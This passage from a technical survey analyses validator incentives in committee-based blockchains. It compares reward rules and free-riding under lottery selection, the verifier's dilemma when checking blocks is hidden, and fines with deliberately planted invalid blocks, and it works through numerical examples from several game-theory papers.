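A chain that pays according to such a certificate would leave out many members who worked. Chaidos and colleagues consider two simpler rules. The chain can pay every member who proves they won the draw, or it can pay every registered participant, as Algorand did until 2022. Either way, the chain needs to check only that the round succeeded.

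Compressing signatures doesn't always destroy the record of who signed. *Threshold Signatures with Private Accountability* (2022) distinguishes threshold signatures that reveal nothing about the signers from ones that identify all of them, and proposes a hybrid in which only the holder of a secret key can trace the signers. A chain could use this tracing to set rewards, but it would then depend on the key holder just as the sharding scheme depended on its coordinator.

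Cardano's *Ouroboros Linear Leios*, a proposed upgrade that adds committee votes to the chain, records every signer in very little space. Its certificate consists of one combined signature and one bit for each committee member, showing whether that member signed. With the default settings, the committee would have about 916 members, so these bits would take about 115 bytes. One bit is enough to identify a member because everyone already has the committee list, which is fixed for each epoch and made up of the largest validators, with no lottery.

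The proposal nevertheless leaves Cardano's rewards unchanged. Those rewards depend on how many blocks a validator produces, so a vote earns nothing by itself. Cardano's designers argue that voting lets more fee-paying transactions through and so increases everyone's rewards. In the participation game, that benefit is part of v, because a member gets it whether or not it votes, as long as the others reach the quorum.

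### Paying selected members who may not have worked

Suppose now that the chain pays everyone the draw selected, and that doing the task costs a further c_o. A selected member can skip the task and still collect. Chaidos and colleagues call this retraction, and it is the same as defecting in the earlier games. With v at zero, the member will work only if

r · D ≥ c_o

This is the free-rider problem of equal sharing again.

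In the example with 60 validators, let both costs be 1 and the reward be 10. The equilibrium then has 48 validators who work when selected and 12 who don't. Each of the 48 is pivotal with probability 10.5%, just enough to justify the cost. If a thirteenth validator stopped working, the other 12 defectors would have more reason to start working. Defectors earn 1.16 per round and workers earn 1.08. The paper gives 0.138 times the reward as the maximum participation cost for this equilibrium, but its own condition gives about 0.208.

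Chaidos and colleagues find the result encouraging because any equilibrium with contributors must have at least (k − 1)/q of them, or 40 in this example. But even with 48 workers, the committee reaches its quorum in only 72% of rounds, and with 40 it would do so in 42%.

The gap is easier to judge from what each rule costs.

| Who receives the reward in a successful round | Reward | Validators who work if selected | Rounds that succeed | Average payout per round |
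|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected members who did the task | 4.49 | 60 | 94% | 78 |
| All selected members | 10 | 48 | 72% | 140 |
| All selected members | 32.1 | 60 | 94% | 557 |
| All participants | 10 | 48 | 72% | 432 |
| All participants | 32.1 | 60 | 94% | 1,814 |

Without a record of who worked, the chain pays nearly twice as much as it would with one, for a committee that fails more than a quarter of the time. Making that committee as reliable as one with a record costs seven times as much as using the record. In this example, a record is worth keeping unless it costs more than about 480 per round. The disadvantage of having no record grows with committee size, because each member is pivotal less often.

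### Paying every participant

The last two rows show the simplest rule, universal payment, under which the chain does not check who won the draw. The reward per person must be as high as before because a selected member still compares c_o with r · D, but the chain now pays it to everyone who registered.

If selected members cannot skip the task, universal payment is much less wasteful. With a participation cost of 1, all 60 validators would take part for a reward of 1.06 each, compared with 3.45 when only selected members are paid. Both rules cost exactly 60 in total if only successful rounds are counted. Chaidos and colleagues conclude that universal payment costs more because their totals include rewards for failed rounds, when the chain pays nothing. The objection to universal payment therefore applies to tasks that members can skip.

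Broad payment also gives holders a reason to pose as several participants. Ferraioli and colleagues study a rule that gives every participant the same share of each round's budget. Under this rule, measured decentralization never falls, and under some conditions everyone keeps taking part. But a holder can collect several shares by splitting its stake among several identities, which also makes the chain look more decentralized than it is.

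### Capacity reserved before the draw

In the games so far, only selected members pay for the task. For some tasks, though, an operator may have to reserve a fast machine or network capacity for the round in advance, and it pays for them even if it isn't selected.

Zhang's three choices (abstain, register only, or register and commit to contributing) apply when committee members are drawn at random. Registering costs c_m and preparing to contribute costs another c_o, and validators pay these costs before the draw. The commitment is binding, so a committed validator always does the task if selected. After a successful round, every registered validator receives r₁, and each selected contributor receives an additional r₂ for verified work.

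Let P be the chance that at least k of all n validators are selected. Full contribution is an equilibrium if and only if two conditions hold:

q · (r₂ · S + v · D) + r₁ · P ≥ c_m + c_o

q · (r₂ · S + (r₁ + v) · D) ≥ c_o

The first makes contributing at least as good as abstaining. The second makes it at least as good as registering and doing nothing. In a large pool whose expected committee is comfortably above the quorum, S and P are close to one and D is close to zero, so the conditions become

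r₁ + q · r₂ ≥ c_m + c_o

q · r₂ ≥ c_o

Suppose there are 1,000 validators, each selected with probability 0.1, and the quorum is 67. The committee has 100 members on average and misses its quorum in about one round in 10,000. Registration costs 1 and preparation costs 2. With no registration reward, a validator spends 3 in every round but receives r₂ in about one round out of ten, so r₂ has to be 30 to cover the validator's costs. Failed rounds raise that by only about 0.002.

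If validators incurred the cost of 2 only when selected, their average cost would be 1.2 and a reward of 12 would be enough. Reserving capacity in advance raises the required reward by a factor of 2.5, because ten validators prepare for every one that works. With reserved capacity, the total payout is 3,000 per round, or 3 for each validator in the pool. This total depends on how many validators prepare, not how many are selected. A designer can reduce it by keeping the pool smaller, but an attacker would then have fewer validators to outnumber.

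The other terms hardly matter at this size. The chance of being pivotal is about 0.004%, so a validator would have to value the chain's success at about 26,000 per round to lower the necessary reward from 30 to 29. Because this chance is so small, registration pay also can't replace contribution pay. If r₂ were zero, r₁ would have to exceed 500,000 to make anyone prepare.

### Paying for registration as well

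A registration reward can replace part of the contribution reward, as long as the sum r₁ + 0.1 · r₂ stays at 3.

| Registration reward | Contribution reward | Average payout per validator | Contributor's average profit | Profit from registering and doing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 3 | 0 | −1.0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 3 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 15 | 3 | 0 | +0.5 |

The payout is the same in every row, so rewarding registration saves nothing when validators are alike, and it makes idleness less costly. At a registration reward of 1, a validator whose preparation costs slightly more than 2 would do better to register and do nothing. At a reward of 1.5, every validator would. With no registration reward, registering without preparing always loses money, so no equilibrium has idle registrants, although everyone abstaining is still an equilibrium.

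Paying validators to register can also reverse the rule that those selected most often do the work. In one of Zhang's examples, the task needs only one contributor, and two validators have selection chances of 0.4 and 0.5. Registering costs 0.03 and preparing costs 0.4, while the rewards are 1 for registration and 0.1 for contribution. In one equilibrium, the validator with the lower chance contributes and earns 0.01 per round, while the other only registers and earns 0.37.

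Unequal selection chances also make it possible for registration pay to save money. In Zhang's earlier example with two validators, contribution pay alone gives the more frequently selected one 10 per round on average, twice its costs. Both validators receive the same registration reward, so replacing part of the contribution reward with it reduces that income to 7.67, while the other validator still receives the 5 it needs. Raising the registration reward above 3 would save nothing more, because the chain would have to keep contribution pay high enough to stop the less frequently selected validator from registering and doing nothing.

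The same reasoning applies to a large pool. Suppose half of 1,000 validators have a selection chance of 0.05 and the other half 0.15, with costs of 1 and 2 as before. Without a registration reward, the contribution reward has to be 60 to keep the first half, which costs an average of 6 per validator. Adding a registration reward of 1 lets the contribution reward fall to 40 and reduces the average cost to 5, a saving of one sixth. However, validators who register and stay idle then break even, which leaves no margin to deter them.

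A minimum stake would save far more. If the chain admitted only the second half, a contribution reward of 20 would cover their costs, and the total payout would be 1,500 instead of 5,000 or 6,000. The expected committee would shrink from 100 to 75, so the chain would have to raise the selection chance to 0.2 to bring it back to 100. The reward could then fall to 15, leaving the payout at 1,500. The drawback is that the pool would have half as many validators.

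### Choosing the reward

These results give a procedure for setting the reward on a chain that draws its committee at random. The example uses the pool of 1,000 validators with a selection chance of 0.1, a quorum of 67 and costs of 1 and 2, but 250 of the validators never take part.

1. Count only the validators likely to take part. Here that is 750, so the draw selects 75 on average instead of 100.
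2. Calculate S, the chance that the draw selects at least k − 1 of the other participants. For 66 out of 749, it is about 87.5%.
3. Add up a participant's average cost per round. If capacity has to be ready before the draw, this is c_m + c_o, or 3. If only selected members pay for the task, it is c_m + q · c_o, or 1.2.
4. Divide that cost by q · S. The smallest sufficient reward is 3/(0.1 × 0.875), or about 34.3. If selection chances differ, use the chance of the least frequently selected validator the chain wants to keep, and check whether a small registration reward or a minimum stake would be cheaper.
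5. Check how often the committee succeeds. Here it reaches its quorum in only about 85% of rounds, and a higher reward would not help, because everyone willing to take part already does. A larger committee would. With a selection chance of 0.3 and a quorum of 201, the success rate rises to about 97% and the necessary reward falls to 10.2, although members have to exchange many more votes.
6. Make sure that the chain can withhold the reward from a selected member that did nothing. If it can't, the reward has to be at least c_o/(q · D) when members prepare before the draw. With the original committee, that is about 700 instead of 34.3.
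7. Multiply the average cost in step 3 by the number of participants to get the average payout. The 750 validators would receive 2,250 per round, with either committee size, and the chain has to be able to raise that much from fees or new currency.

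## When nobody can see who checked the block

The blockchain records whether a committee member voted, but not whether they checked the block first. A reward rule can therefore refuse to pay members who don't vote, but it can't single out members who sign without checking. The sharding and Algorand games avoid this problem by leaving members who sign without checking out of the model.

Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues made checking and voting separate choices in their 2019 game, which they revised over several years. The published version, *Committee-Based Blockchains as Games between Opportunistic Players and Adversaries* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2024), also makes members pay a fine if they voted for an invalid block. Invalid blocks still get through when the fine is limited. Their earlier working paper with the same title has no fines, so it is easier to see the effect of hidden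 checking alone.

### The game

The n members stand on a list in an order that everyone knows. Member 1 proposes a block in round 1. If the block misses the quorum ν, member 2 proposes one in round 2, and so on for at most n rounds. Every other member decides whether to check the block and whether to vote for it. Four quantities determine the payoffs:

- C is the cost of building a block, and also the cost of checking one.
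- c is the cost of sending a block or a vote.
- R is the reward that each member who voted for a block receives if the committee accepts it.
- κ is the loss that every opportunistic member suffers if the committee accepts an invalid block, whether or not it voted for it. It stands for the damage to the chain's reputation, and so to the currency that members hold.

Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues assume κ > R > C > c > 0. Adversaries ignore costs, know who everyone is and act together. They most want the committee to accept an invalid block, and otherwise to accept nothing. There are at most f̄ adversaries, and f̄ is smaller than both ν and n − ν, so they cannot pass a block by themselves and the other members can always pass one without them.

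The example for the rest of this section has ten members, a quorum of seven and exactly two adversaries at random places on the list. Members know there are two adversaries but not who they are. Checking costs 2 and voting costs 1, the reward is 5, and the loss is 27. An opportunistic member knows that it is not an adversary, so it estimates a 2/9 chance that the first proposer is an adversary.

### No blocks, or unread ones

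If nobody else is going to vote, a single vote costs 1 and changes nothing. A proposer that expects no votes has no reason to spend 3 on building and sending a block. So there is an equilibrium in which no member ever proposes a block and everyone gets 0.

In a 2021 draft, Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues wrote that the chain could easily solve this by refunding the cost of voting, since it can observe votes. The later working paper is rightly less optimistic. With a refund, a lone voter breaks even instead of losing 1, but still gains nothing by voting. A refund also gives members no incentive to check the block.

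In another equilibrium, opportunistic proposers send valid blocks, adversaries send invalid ones, and opportunistic members vote for every block without checking it. A valid block gets eight votes and an invalid one gets all ten, so the first block always passes, and one in five is invalid. An opportunistic voter expects a payoff of 5 − 1 − (2/9) × 27 = −2, which is worse than having no blocks.

No single member can improve on this. A member that checked would pay 2, lose the reward whenever it refused to vote, and still suffer the shared loss, because an invalid block would collect nine votes without it. A member that never voted would forfeit the net 4 it earns from each block. An opportunistic proposer could save 2 by skipping its turn, but the next proposer might be an adversary. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues show that building the block is the better choice if C is at most κ/(n − 1),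 which is 3 here.

Paying only members who vote with the majority would not help, as Motepalli and Jacobsen's result suggested, because the majority here votes for everything. a16z crypto's *The problem with slashing or majority rewards*, an analysis from the investment firm's research arm, reaches a similar conclusion about voters in general. Such a rule can produce informed votes, but it would probably be prohibitively expensive because voters can try to guess what the majority will do.

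### Votes attract votes, and checks replace checks

Under equal sharing, a vote beyond the quorum earned its sender nothing. When the chain pays only voters, a member gains 4 by voting if it expects at least six other votes, and loses 1 if it expects five or fewer. More votes from others never make a member less willing to vote, so economists call the votes strategic complements.

The table covers one opportunistic member in round 1, for different numbers of checkers among the other seven opportunistic members. The rest of the seven vote blindly (without checking), and the two adversaries vote for any invalid block. In the last column, the next round, if there is one, is worth 2 to the member.

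| Others who check | Votes for an invalid block if this member votes blindly | Votes if it checks | Its gain from checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 8 to 10 | 7 to 9 | −2.89 |
| exactly 3 | 7 | 6 | +3.56 |
| 4 to 7 | 3 to 6 | 2 to 5 | −1.78 |

Once four others check, an invalid block will fail anyway, so another check is wasted. This is why Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues call checks strategic substitutes, but the label fits only the lower part of the table. When fewer than three others check, an invalid block will pass whatever this member does, so checking is also a coordination problem, as they acknowledge. A check is worthwhile only when exactly three others also check.

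Four members who always check on principle would therefore protect this committee. They would also remove everyone else's reason to check.

### Why telling everyone to check fails

The prescribed protocol is the designers' instruction to every member to check each block and vote only for valid ones. If everyone except the two adversaries followed it, an invalid block would get only two votes. One lazy member who voted without checking would raise the count to three, still far below seven. That member saves the checking cost of 2 but wastes a vote, which costs 1, when the block is invalid. This happens 2/9 of the time, so the member gains 1.78 on average, as the last row of the table shows.

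In general, the prescribed protocol is not an equilibrium whenever

ν > f̄ + 1

A higher quorum does not give members a reason to check blocks. With a quorum of eight, a valid block would need the vote of every opportunistic member, so each would have a reason to vote. But a lazy member can meet that requirement by voting for every block without checking any.

This result undercuts the usual security argument for voting protocols, in which every member is either faulty or correct and the outcome is sound as long as few enough are faulty. Here a single adversary can be enough to get an invalid block accepted, because the other members follow the protocol only when it pays.

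### Six members check and four only vote

If members have a reason to check only when their check can decide the outcome, the protocol has to leave some of the checking undone. Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues construct an equilibrium that does this by position on the list. In each of the first f̄ rounds, the members up to number

n − ν + f̄ + 1

check the block and vote only if it is valid. Those after them vote without checking. With ten members, a quorum of seven and two adversaries, this number is 6, so members 1 to 6 check and members 7 to 10 do not.

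Suppose an adversary proposes an invalid block and both adversaries are among the first six members. The block gets six votes, two from the adversaries and four from members 7 to 10, which is one short of the quorum. If any of the four opportunistic checkers had voted without looking, the block would have reached the quorum. If the second adversary is instead one of members 7 to 10, the block gets only five votes, so it would still fall short if one checker voted without looking. A valid block gets eight votes in either case.

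The formula leaves ν − f̄ − 1 members who vote blindly, so they and f̄ adversaries always total ν − 1. A check decides the outcome only if both adversaries are among the checkers, but a checker cannot rule that out.

With two adversaries at random places, 80% of blocks pass in round 1 and about 18% in round 2. In the remaining 2%, members 1 and 2 are both adversaries and the committee has rejected both their blocks. Everyone then knows that only opportunistic members are left, so nobody checks any more. Building a block costs the proposer 2, while a member that waits will earn the same reward from someone else's block, so members 3 to 9 free-ride by passing up their turns. Member 10 has the last turn and builds the block.

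A checker checks 1 + 2/9 = 1.22 times on average, because it checks again in round 2 only if the first block was invalid. Its expected payoff is 5 − 1 − 1.22 × 2 = 1.56. A member that only votes sends 1.25 votes on average, counting the one for member 10's block, and gets 3.75. Both are better off than in either bad equilibrium.

### Conditions on the loss and the reward

The equilibrium holds if no checker gains by voting blindly. In round 1, a checker decides the outcome if the proposer is an adversary (2/9) and the other adversary is among the four remaining checkers rather than among members 7 to 10 (1/2), which makes a chance of 1/9. If it votes blindly once and then returns to checking, it avoids the cost of one check, but it faces the loss κ in that 1/9 of cases. In another 1/9 of cases, it wastes a vote on an invalid block that fails, and has to check in round 2. Comparing the two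 payoffs,

R − c − (11/9)C ≥ R − c − (1/9)κ − (1/9)(c + C)

gives κ ≥ 10C − c, or 19 with the costs in the example. In round 2, the member knows that the first proposer was an adversary. The chance that the second is one too is 1/8, and then a lazy checker always lets the block through. The condition becomes κ ≥ 8C, or 16. The loss of 27 satisfies both. The working paper states the general condition through functions of the round number that have no simple closed form.

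R cancels out of the comparison. A lazy member collects the same reward as a diligent one, so a designer cannot buy checking by paying voters more. The reward has a separate job, which is to make checking better than doing nothing. A checker that sat out round 1 would save 2 and lose a net 4 whenever the block was valid, so the condition is

R ≥ c + (9/7)C

or about 3.6. The formula in the working paper gives 3.5 because it counts the member itself among the possible adversaries.

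### The quorum as an incentive tool

Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues suggest two ways to reach the equilibrium in which blocks get checked. One is to rewrite the instructions so that only the members up to the threshold have to check. Members then don't need to work out the equilibrium themselves, and each has a reason to expect the others to follow it. Thomas Schelling called such an expected choice a focal point. The bad equilibria remain, though. If members expect everyone to vote without checking, the six checkers have no more reason to check than before.

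The other fix is to lower the quorum to f̄ + 1, which is three in the example. An invalid block then gets two votes from the adversaries, and any member who votes without checking adds the third. Every member's check can decide the outcome, so following the original instructions to check everything becomes an equilibrium for the first f̄ rounds.

In the 2019 version, Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues suggested that a high quorum keeps invalid blocks out but makes it more likely that the committee accepts nothing. Once checking is a choice, part of this reverses, and a high quorum also weakens the defence against invalid blocks, because lazy members can rely on the adversaries' votes falling well short of the quorum.

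The table shows the choices for ten members and two adversaries, with checking at 2 and voting at 1.

| Quorum | Members told to check | Members told only to vote | Smallest sufficient loss | Fewest members that two quorums can share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| 4 | 9 | 1 | 16 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 16 | 0 |
| 6 | 7 | 3 | 16 | 2 |
| 7 | 6 | 4 | 19 | 4 |

The last column shows why a real network should not lower its quorum. As in Tendermint, any two quorums must share at least one non-adversary to rule out rival blocks. Here that takes three shared members, which only a quorum of seven guarantees. The game does not need this protection, because each proposer can send only one block and every message arrives.

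Larger committees leave more room in choosing the quorum. With 100 members and at most 10 adversaries, any quorum of 56 or more protects against rival blocks. At the usual quorum of 67, the formula has 44 members checking the block and 56 only voting. Lowering the quorum to 56 raises the number of checkers to 55 and leaves 45 only voting. It also gives each checker about ten times the chance of deciding the outcome in round 1, for a reason explained later with the shared loss. However, the chain no longer withstands up to 32 adversaries.

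Instructing only a subset of members to check also uses up the safety margin. Suppose a checker's software wrongly approves an invalid block 1% of the time. When both adversaries are among members 1 to 6, four real checkers remain, and a single error among them lets an invalid block pass, which happens about 4% of the time. If the protocol told member 7 to check as well, it would take two errors, and the rate would fall to 0.1%. But the extra checker would also weaken each member's incentive to check, because a lazy checker would then do harm only if another one erred. The loss needed to keep members checking would rise from 19 to about 380.

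### Paying everyone instead of the voters

Participation-based sharing looked clearly better than equal sharing when voting was the only work. *Rational Behaviors in Committee-Based Blockchains* (Amoussou-Guenou, Biais and colleagues, 2020) compares the two when members can also skip checking the block. The model has a single round and no adversaries, and invalid blocks occur when an otherwise willing proposer sends one by mistake, with a small probability p.

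With ten members and a quorum of seven, the possible equilibria are these.

| | Only voters receive the reward | All members receive the reward |
|---|---|---|
| No block | nobody votes | nobody votes |
| Invalid blocks pass | all ten vote unread | no such equilibrium |
| Only valid blocks pass | four check, six vote unread | one checks, six vote unread, three do nothing |
| Cost of accepting a valid block | 10 votes and 4 checks, or 18 | 7 votes and 1 check, or 9 |

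Paying all ten members, whether or not they vote, eliminates the equilibrium in which members approve blocks without checking them. If more than seven voted, the extra voters would stop, since they would be paid anyway. With exactly seven voters, any one of them can stop an invalid block by checking it and withholding its vote, so one member does check. When only voters are paid, all ten want to vote, and if one member checks and withholds its vote, the other nine can still pass the block. If the quorum were ten instead of seven, a single member who checked could stop the block, and the equilibrium without checking would disappear even when only voters are paid.

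Under both rules, checking requires

κ ≥ R − c + C/p

With a reward of 5 and an invalid block in one proposal out of ten, the loss has to be at least 24 for checking to be worthwhile. If only one proposal in a hundred is invalid, it has to be at least 204. The rarer invalid blocks are, the less reason members have to check, so checking is most likely to lapse on a chain with no recent trouble. Unlike in the game with several rounds, a higher reward weakens the incentive to check. A member that votes for a block without checking it collects the reward even if the block is invalid, while a member that rejects the block gets nothing, because there is no later round to earn from.

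Amoussou-Guenou and colleagues conclude that paying all members deserves more investigation, since it needs fewer messages and never lets an invalid block through in equilibrium. The case for it is weaker than it looks in the table. Paying everyone again requires exactly a quorum to vote, and there are 840 ways to assign the roles among ten members. The checker also earns the least. With p at 10%, it nets 1.6, while a member that only votes nets 3.5 and an idle one nets 4.5. If each machine fails 1% of the time, a committee with exactly seven voters misses its quorum in about 7% of rounds, while one with ten voters almost never does. Two adversaries among the seven could also stop every block by withholding their votes.

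Keeping the number of blind votes below the quorum protects the committee. A protocol that pays only voters can also do this by naming the members who check the block, so a designer could take this useful part of the result without the rest.

### When the assumptions fail

The index rule needs an ordered list of committee members. Tendermint already has one because members propose in a fixed rotation, and the chain can rotate the list so that the same members do not always do the checking. This matters because a checker earns less than half as much as a member that only votes. On Algorand, nobody knows who is on the committee until the votes arrive, so members cannot look up their position.

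Members could instead check at random, each with some fixed probability. In the ten-member committee, a member's check is most likely to matter when the other opportunistic members check with probability 3/7, and even then it matters in only 29% of cases. More than half the time, fewer than four of the eight opportunistic members would check, and an invalid block would pass. The list provides exactly the right number of checkers.

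Lost messages do more damage than delay. eth2book describes the network that real validators use as unreliable and asynchronous. A valid block in the example gets eight votes, so losing two of them makes it fail. In the game, only adversaries' blocks fail, and members rely on that when they stop checking in round 3. Suppose members 1 and 2 are opportunistic and the network loses enough votes to make both their blocks fail. Members who follow the equilibrium by round number now stop checking. Opportunistic proposers also skip their turns until round 10, so the next block comes from one of the two adversaries, and everyone votes for it without checking it. A protocol built on this rule should let members stop checking only after the checkers have found f̄ invalid blocks, however many rounds have failed.

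The shared loss has to be large for each checker individually. A validator that holds little of the chain's currency loses little when the currency falls, so the checkers should probably be the largest holders. Committee size matters far more. With 100 members, 10 adversaries and a quorum of 67, one of the 44 checkers decides the outcome in round 1 only if an adversary is proposing and the other nine are also among the first 44. The chance of this is about 1 in 35,000, so the loss would have to be about 66,000, or 33,000 times the cost of a check. Lowering the quorum to 56 reduces the required loss to about 6,700. The equilibrium still exists in theory at this size, but reputation alone is unlikely to sustain it, since each member would have to bear such a large loss separately.

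The calculation also depends on how many adversaries members expect. The formula uses the maximum, f̄, but a check can matter only if the actual number reaches it. If the ten-member committee has only one adversary, an invalid block gets at most five votes, and one lazy checker raises that to six, which is still too few. If members think one adversary is as likely as two, the loss needed to keep them checking doubles from 19 to about 38, so the example's loss of 27 is no longer enough.

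Underestimating the number of adversaries is dangerous in another way. If there are three adversaries and the protocol was built for two, all three are among the first six members in one committee out of six. Any block that one of them proposes then gets three votes from the adversaries and four from members 7 to 10, which is enough to pass even though every checker did its job. If all the opportunistic members checked every block, the committee would withstand six adversaries. The index rule gives up that protection to provide members with a reason to check, so a designer using it needs a much better estimate of the number of adversaries than ordinary fault tolerance requires.

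## Fines and deliberate invalid blocks as a test of checking

The six checkers in the ten-member committee checked because any one of them might have decided the outcome, and that incentive almost disappears in a committee of 100. A fine for voting for an invalid block does not depend on committee size, because each member pays it separately. But a fine can only punish skipped checks if there are invalid blocks to vote for, and a well-run chain has hardly any.

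Zhao, Chen and Zhou (2024) prove in *It Takes Two* that no reward rule has an equilibrium in which the proposer is certain to be honest and the members are certain to check. The proof assumes that members can report only "valid" or "invalid", that an honest proposer's block always passes the check, and that checking has a cost. If the proposer is honest, a member that checks always reports "valid", so a member that reports "valid" without checking gets the same reward and avoids the cost.

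This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma, and it also affects mining. *Data-Driven Model-Based Analysis of the Ethereum Verifier's Dilemma* (2020) explains that a miner that skips checking gets a head start on the next block but may build on a block that other miners reject. One way to avoid the problem is to have honest proposers submit invalid blocks on purpose, so that the theorem's second condition no longer holds.

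### A game with three kinds of members

*BAR Nash Equilibrium and Application to Blockchain Design* analyses fines and deliberate invalid blocks together. BAR stands for Byzantine, altruistic and rational. A committee of n members has f Byzantine members, who are adversaries or have faulty machines, g rational members, who are opportunistic, and h altruistic members, who follow the protocol even when it costs them money.

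Members choose separately whether to check a block and whether to vote for it, as in the ten-member game, but each round's proposer is now chosen at random. The chain accepts a block that gets Q votes. An opportunistic member receives r if it voted for an accepted block, loses c if it checked, and loses L if the chain accepts an invalid block, whether or not the member voted for that block.

L is much larger than r, which is much larger than c. Only three strategies are worth considering: check and vote only for valid blocks, vote blindly, or do nothing.

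The paper's solution concept adapts the Nash equilibrium to this mixture. Opportunistic members are in a BAR Nash equilibrium if each one's strategy satisfies

sᵢ* ∈ argmax (over sᵢ) min (over s_F) uᵢ(s_F, sᵢ, s*_others, s_H)

Here s_F is the adversaries' strategies, s*_others is the other opportunistic members' strategies, and s_H is the protocol, which altruistic members always follow. Each opportunistic member chooses the strategy with the highest worst-case payoff over everything the adversaries could do. Such an equilibrium exists under mild conditions similar to those for Nash equilibria.

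A designer never knows f and g exactly, so the paper defines two kinds of stable equilibrium. A locally stable equilibrium still holds after small changes in these numbers, and a globally stable one holds for every number of adversaries and opportunistic members up to stated limits.

### Fines alone, and fines with planted blocks

In a committee of 100 with a quorum of 67 and no fines, universal checking is an equilibrium only if there are exactly 66 adversaries, one fewer than the quorum. That many adversaries could stop any valid block from being approved. Blind voting is an equilibrium for almost any mix of members.

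The first change is a fine F for any member that votes for an invalid block, whether or not the chain accepts it. If adversaries always propose invalid blocks, a share f/n of all blocks is invalid, and checking becomes an equilibrium when

f ≥ (c/F) · n and f ≤ n − Q

With a checking cost of 2 and a fine of 105, the equilibrium holds when the committee has between 2 and 33 adversaries. If there are ten, the equilibrium is locally stable, because it survives a few more or fewer. It is not globally stable, because it fails when there are no adversaries or only one.

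The solution concept assumes that members always prepare for the worst, but members who learn from experience would stop checking if they saw no fines. An adversary could exploit this by proposing only valid blocks for a month.

The second change fills this gap by giving each proposer a small chance of drawing the right to propose an invalid block. If these blocks are frequent enough, checking is a better strategy than blind voting whatever the mix of members, and checking is an equilibrium for any number of adversaries from 0 to 33. Neither change removes the equilibrium in which opportunistic members do nothing if the altruistic members are at least two short of a quorum.

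### How many blocks to plant

Let p be the share of rounds with a planted block, and suppose all other blocks are valid and accepted. A member's average payoff per round is

checking: (1 − p) · r − c

voting blindly: (1 − p) · r − p · F

so it checks if p · F is greater than c. The committee's size, its quorum and the number of adversaries do not appear in this condition. In a committee of 100, a fine of 105 can do the job that took a shared loss of about 66,000 with pivotal checkers, if slightly more than 1.9% of blocks are planted.

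The threshold depends slightly on who receives rewards for planted blocks. If the chain pays the usual reward to members that reject a planted block, a blind voter misses that reward and pays the fine, so the condition becomes p · (F + r) > c. With a reward of 5, the threshold falls to 1.8%. If blind voters can instead collect the reward on a planted block before anyone exposes it, the condition is p · (F − r) > c and the threshold is 2%.

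The paper's own condition is p > (r + c)/F, or 6.7% here. It is stricter than necessary because it counts blind voters as earning a reward on an invalid block in every round, but only a share p of rounds have an invalid block.

Deliberately invalid blocks use up rounds that could have carried transactions. The table uses the cautious version of the formula, p = c/(F − r), and assumes 2.5-second rounds, as in the Tendermint test with 128 validators.

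| Fine | Share of blocks planted | One planted block every | Average time per real block | Rounds of profit that one fine wipes out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 10% | 25 seconds | 2.78 seconds | 10 |
| 105 | 2% | 2 minutes | 2.55 seconds | 36 |
| 1,005 | 0.2% | 21 minutes | 2.51 seconds | 336 |
| 10,005 | 0.02% | 3.5 hours | 2.50 seconds | 3,336 |

A failed round can take longer than a successful one, because members may wait for votes that never arrive. If a failed round takes 10 seconds, deliberately making 2% of blocks invalid raises the average round time from 2.5 to 2.7 seconds. This delay is small, and a designer can nearly eliminate it by raising the fine.

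Planted blocks cause a less obvious delay if members do not check. Blind voters would give a planted block a quorum, so the chain would accept it. The proposer would then have to reveal that it was planted before anyone relied on it. Since nobody else knows which blocks are planted, users would have to wait for a possible reveal after every block.

### Leaving the errors to a dishonest proposer

A chain could also plant no invalid blocks and rely on real fraud to keep members alert. Liu and Zeng (2025), in *Games in Public Announcement*, study this case for optimistic rollups, systems that process transactions off the main blockchain and post only the results there. The chain accepts a result unless somebody proves it wrong within a set period. An aggregator posts the results, and each of n validators can check them or free-ride.

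The aggregator never settles on a fixed choice. If it were always honest, nobody would check, and it would start to cheat. If it always cheated, validators would catch it. In equilibrium it cheats some of the time, and the validators check just often enough to make it indifferent. The chance that nobody checks is then

A = (B + S)/(Z + S)

where B is the aggregator's reward for an honest block, S is its deposit and Z is what it can steal. If these are 10, 100 and 1,000, nobody checks 10% of the time.

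In most of the equilibria, some validators never check. In the symmetric equilibria, m validators check with the same probability and the other n − m are pure free-riders. An equilibrium in which all n sometimes check always exists. Whether the others exist depends on

R = (T/n + φ)/(δS)

where T is the reward that validators share for an accepted block, φ is the fine for backing a bad block that someone else catches, and δS is the part of the aggregator's deposit that goes to whoever catches it. Each m has its own threshold, which rises with m, and the equilibrium exists if R is at or below it. The threshold for a single checker is always one-half.

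Suppose there are ten validators with a checking cost of 2, a shared reward of 10 and a δS of 50.

| Fine φ | R | Possible numbers of validators who sometimes check | Expected theft per block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.22 | 1 to 10 | 4.1 to 6.6 |
| 30 | 0.62 | 2 to 10 | 3.8 to 4.2 |
| 60 | 1.22 | 10 | 2.7 |

With the smallest fine there are ten kinds of equilibrium. In one, a single validator checks 90% of the time while the other nine never do, and the aggregator cheats on 4.1% of blocks. In another, all ten validators check 21% of the time each, and the aggregator cheats on 6.6% of blocks. Liu and Zeng find that the loss is lowest in the equilibrium with the fewest checkers, because validators have less reason to check when they may have to split the prize.

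They therefore suggest lowering R to make such equilibria possible. In this example, raising the fine works better, even though it raises R to 1.22. It leaves no equilibrium with pure free-riders and cuts the expected theft to 2.7.

Liu and Zeng also recommend lower checking costs, lower rewards for honest blocks, more validators, and a larger share of the deposit for whoever catches a cheat. They recommend reducing the aggregator's deposit too, but this does not always help. With a fine of 10 and all ten validators taking part, the expected theft is 6.1 with a deposit of 50 and 6.6 with a deposit of 100, but only 2.7 with a deposit of 1,000.

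Under every setting in the table, the aggregator occasionally steals, because only real fraud makes checking worthwhile. Deliberately planted invalid blocks keep members checking without real theft.

### Who plants the blocks

In the 2024 proposal, the draw could work like Algorand's private lottery. The proposer signs data from the previous block, and the signature determines whether the proposer may deliberately propose an invalid block. After the vote, the proposer reveals the signature and collects its usual reward, and the members that voted for the invalid block pay the fine.

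Other members can't distinguish an invalid block planted as a test from a real attack, but the proposer can warn its friends. If it holds several seats, it can also protect those, so only outsiders pay the fines.

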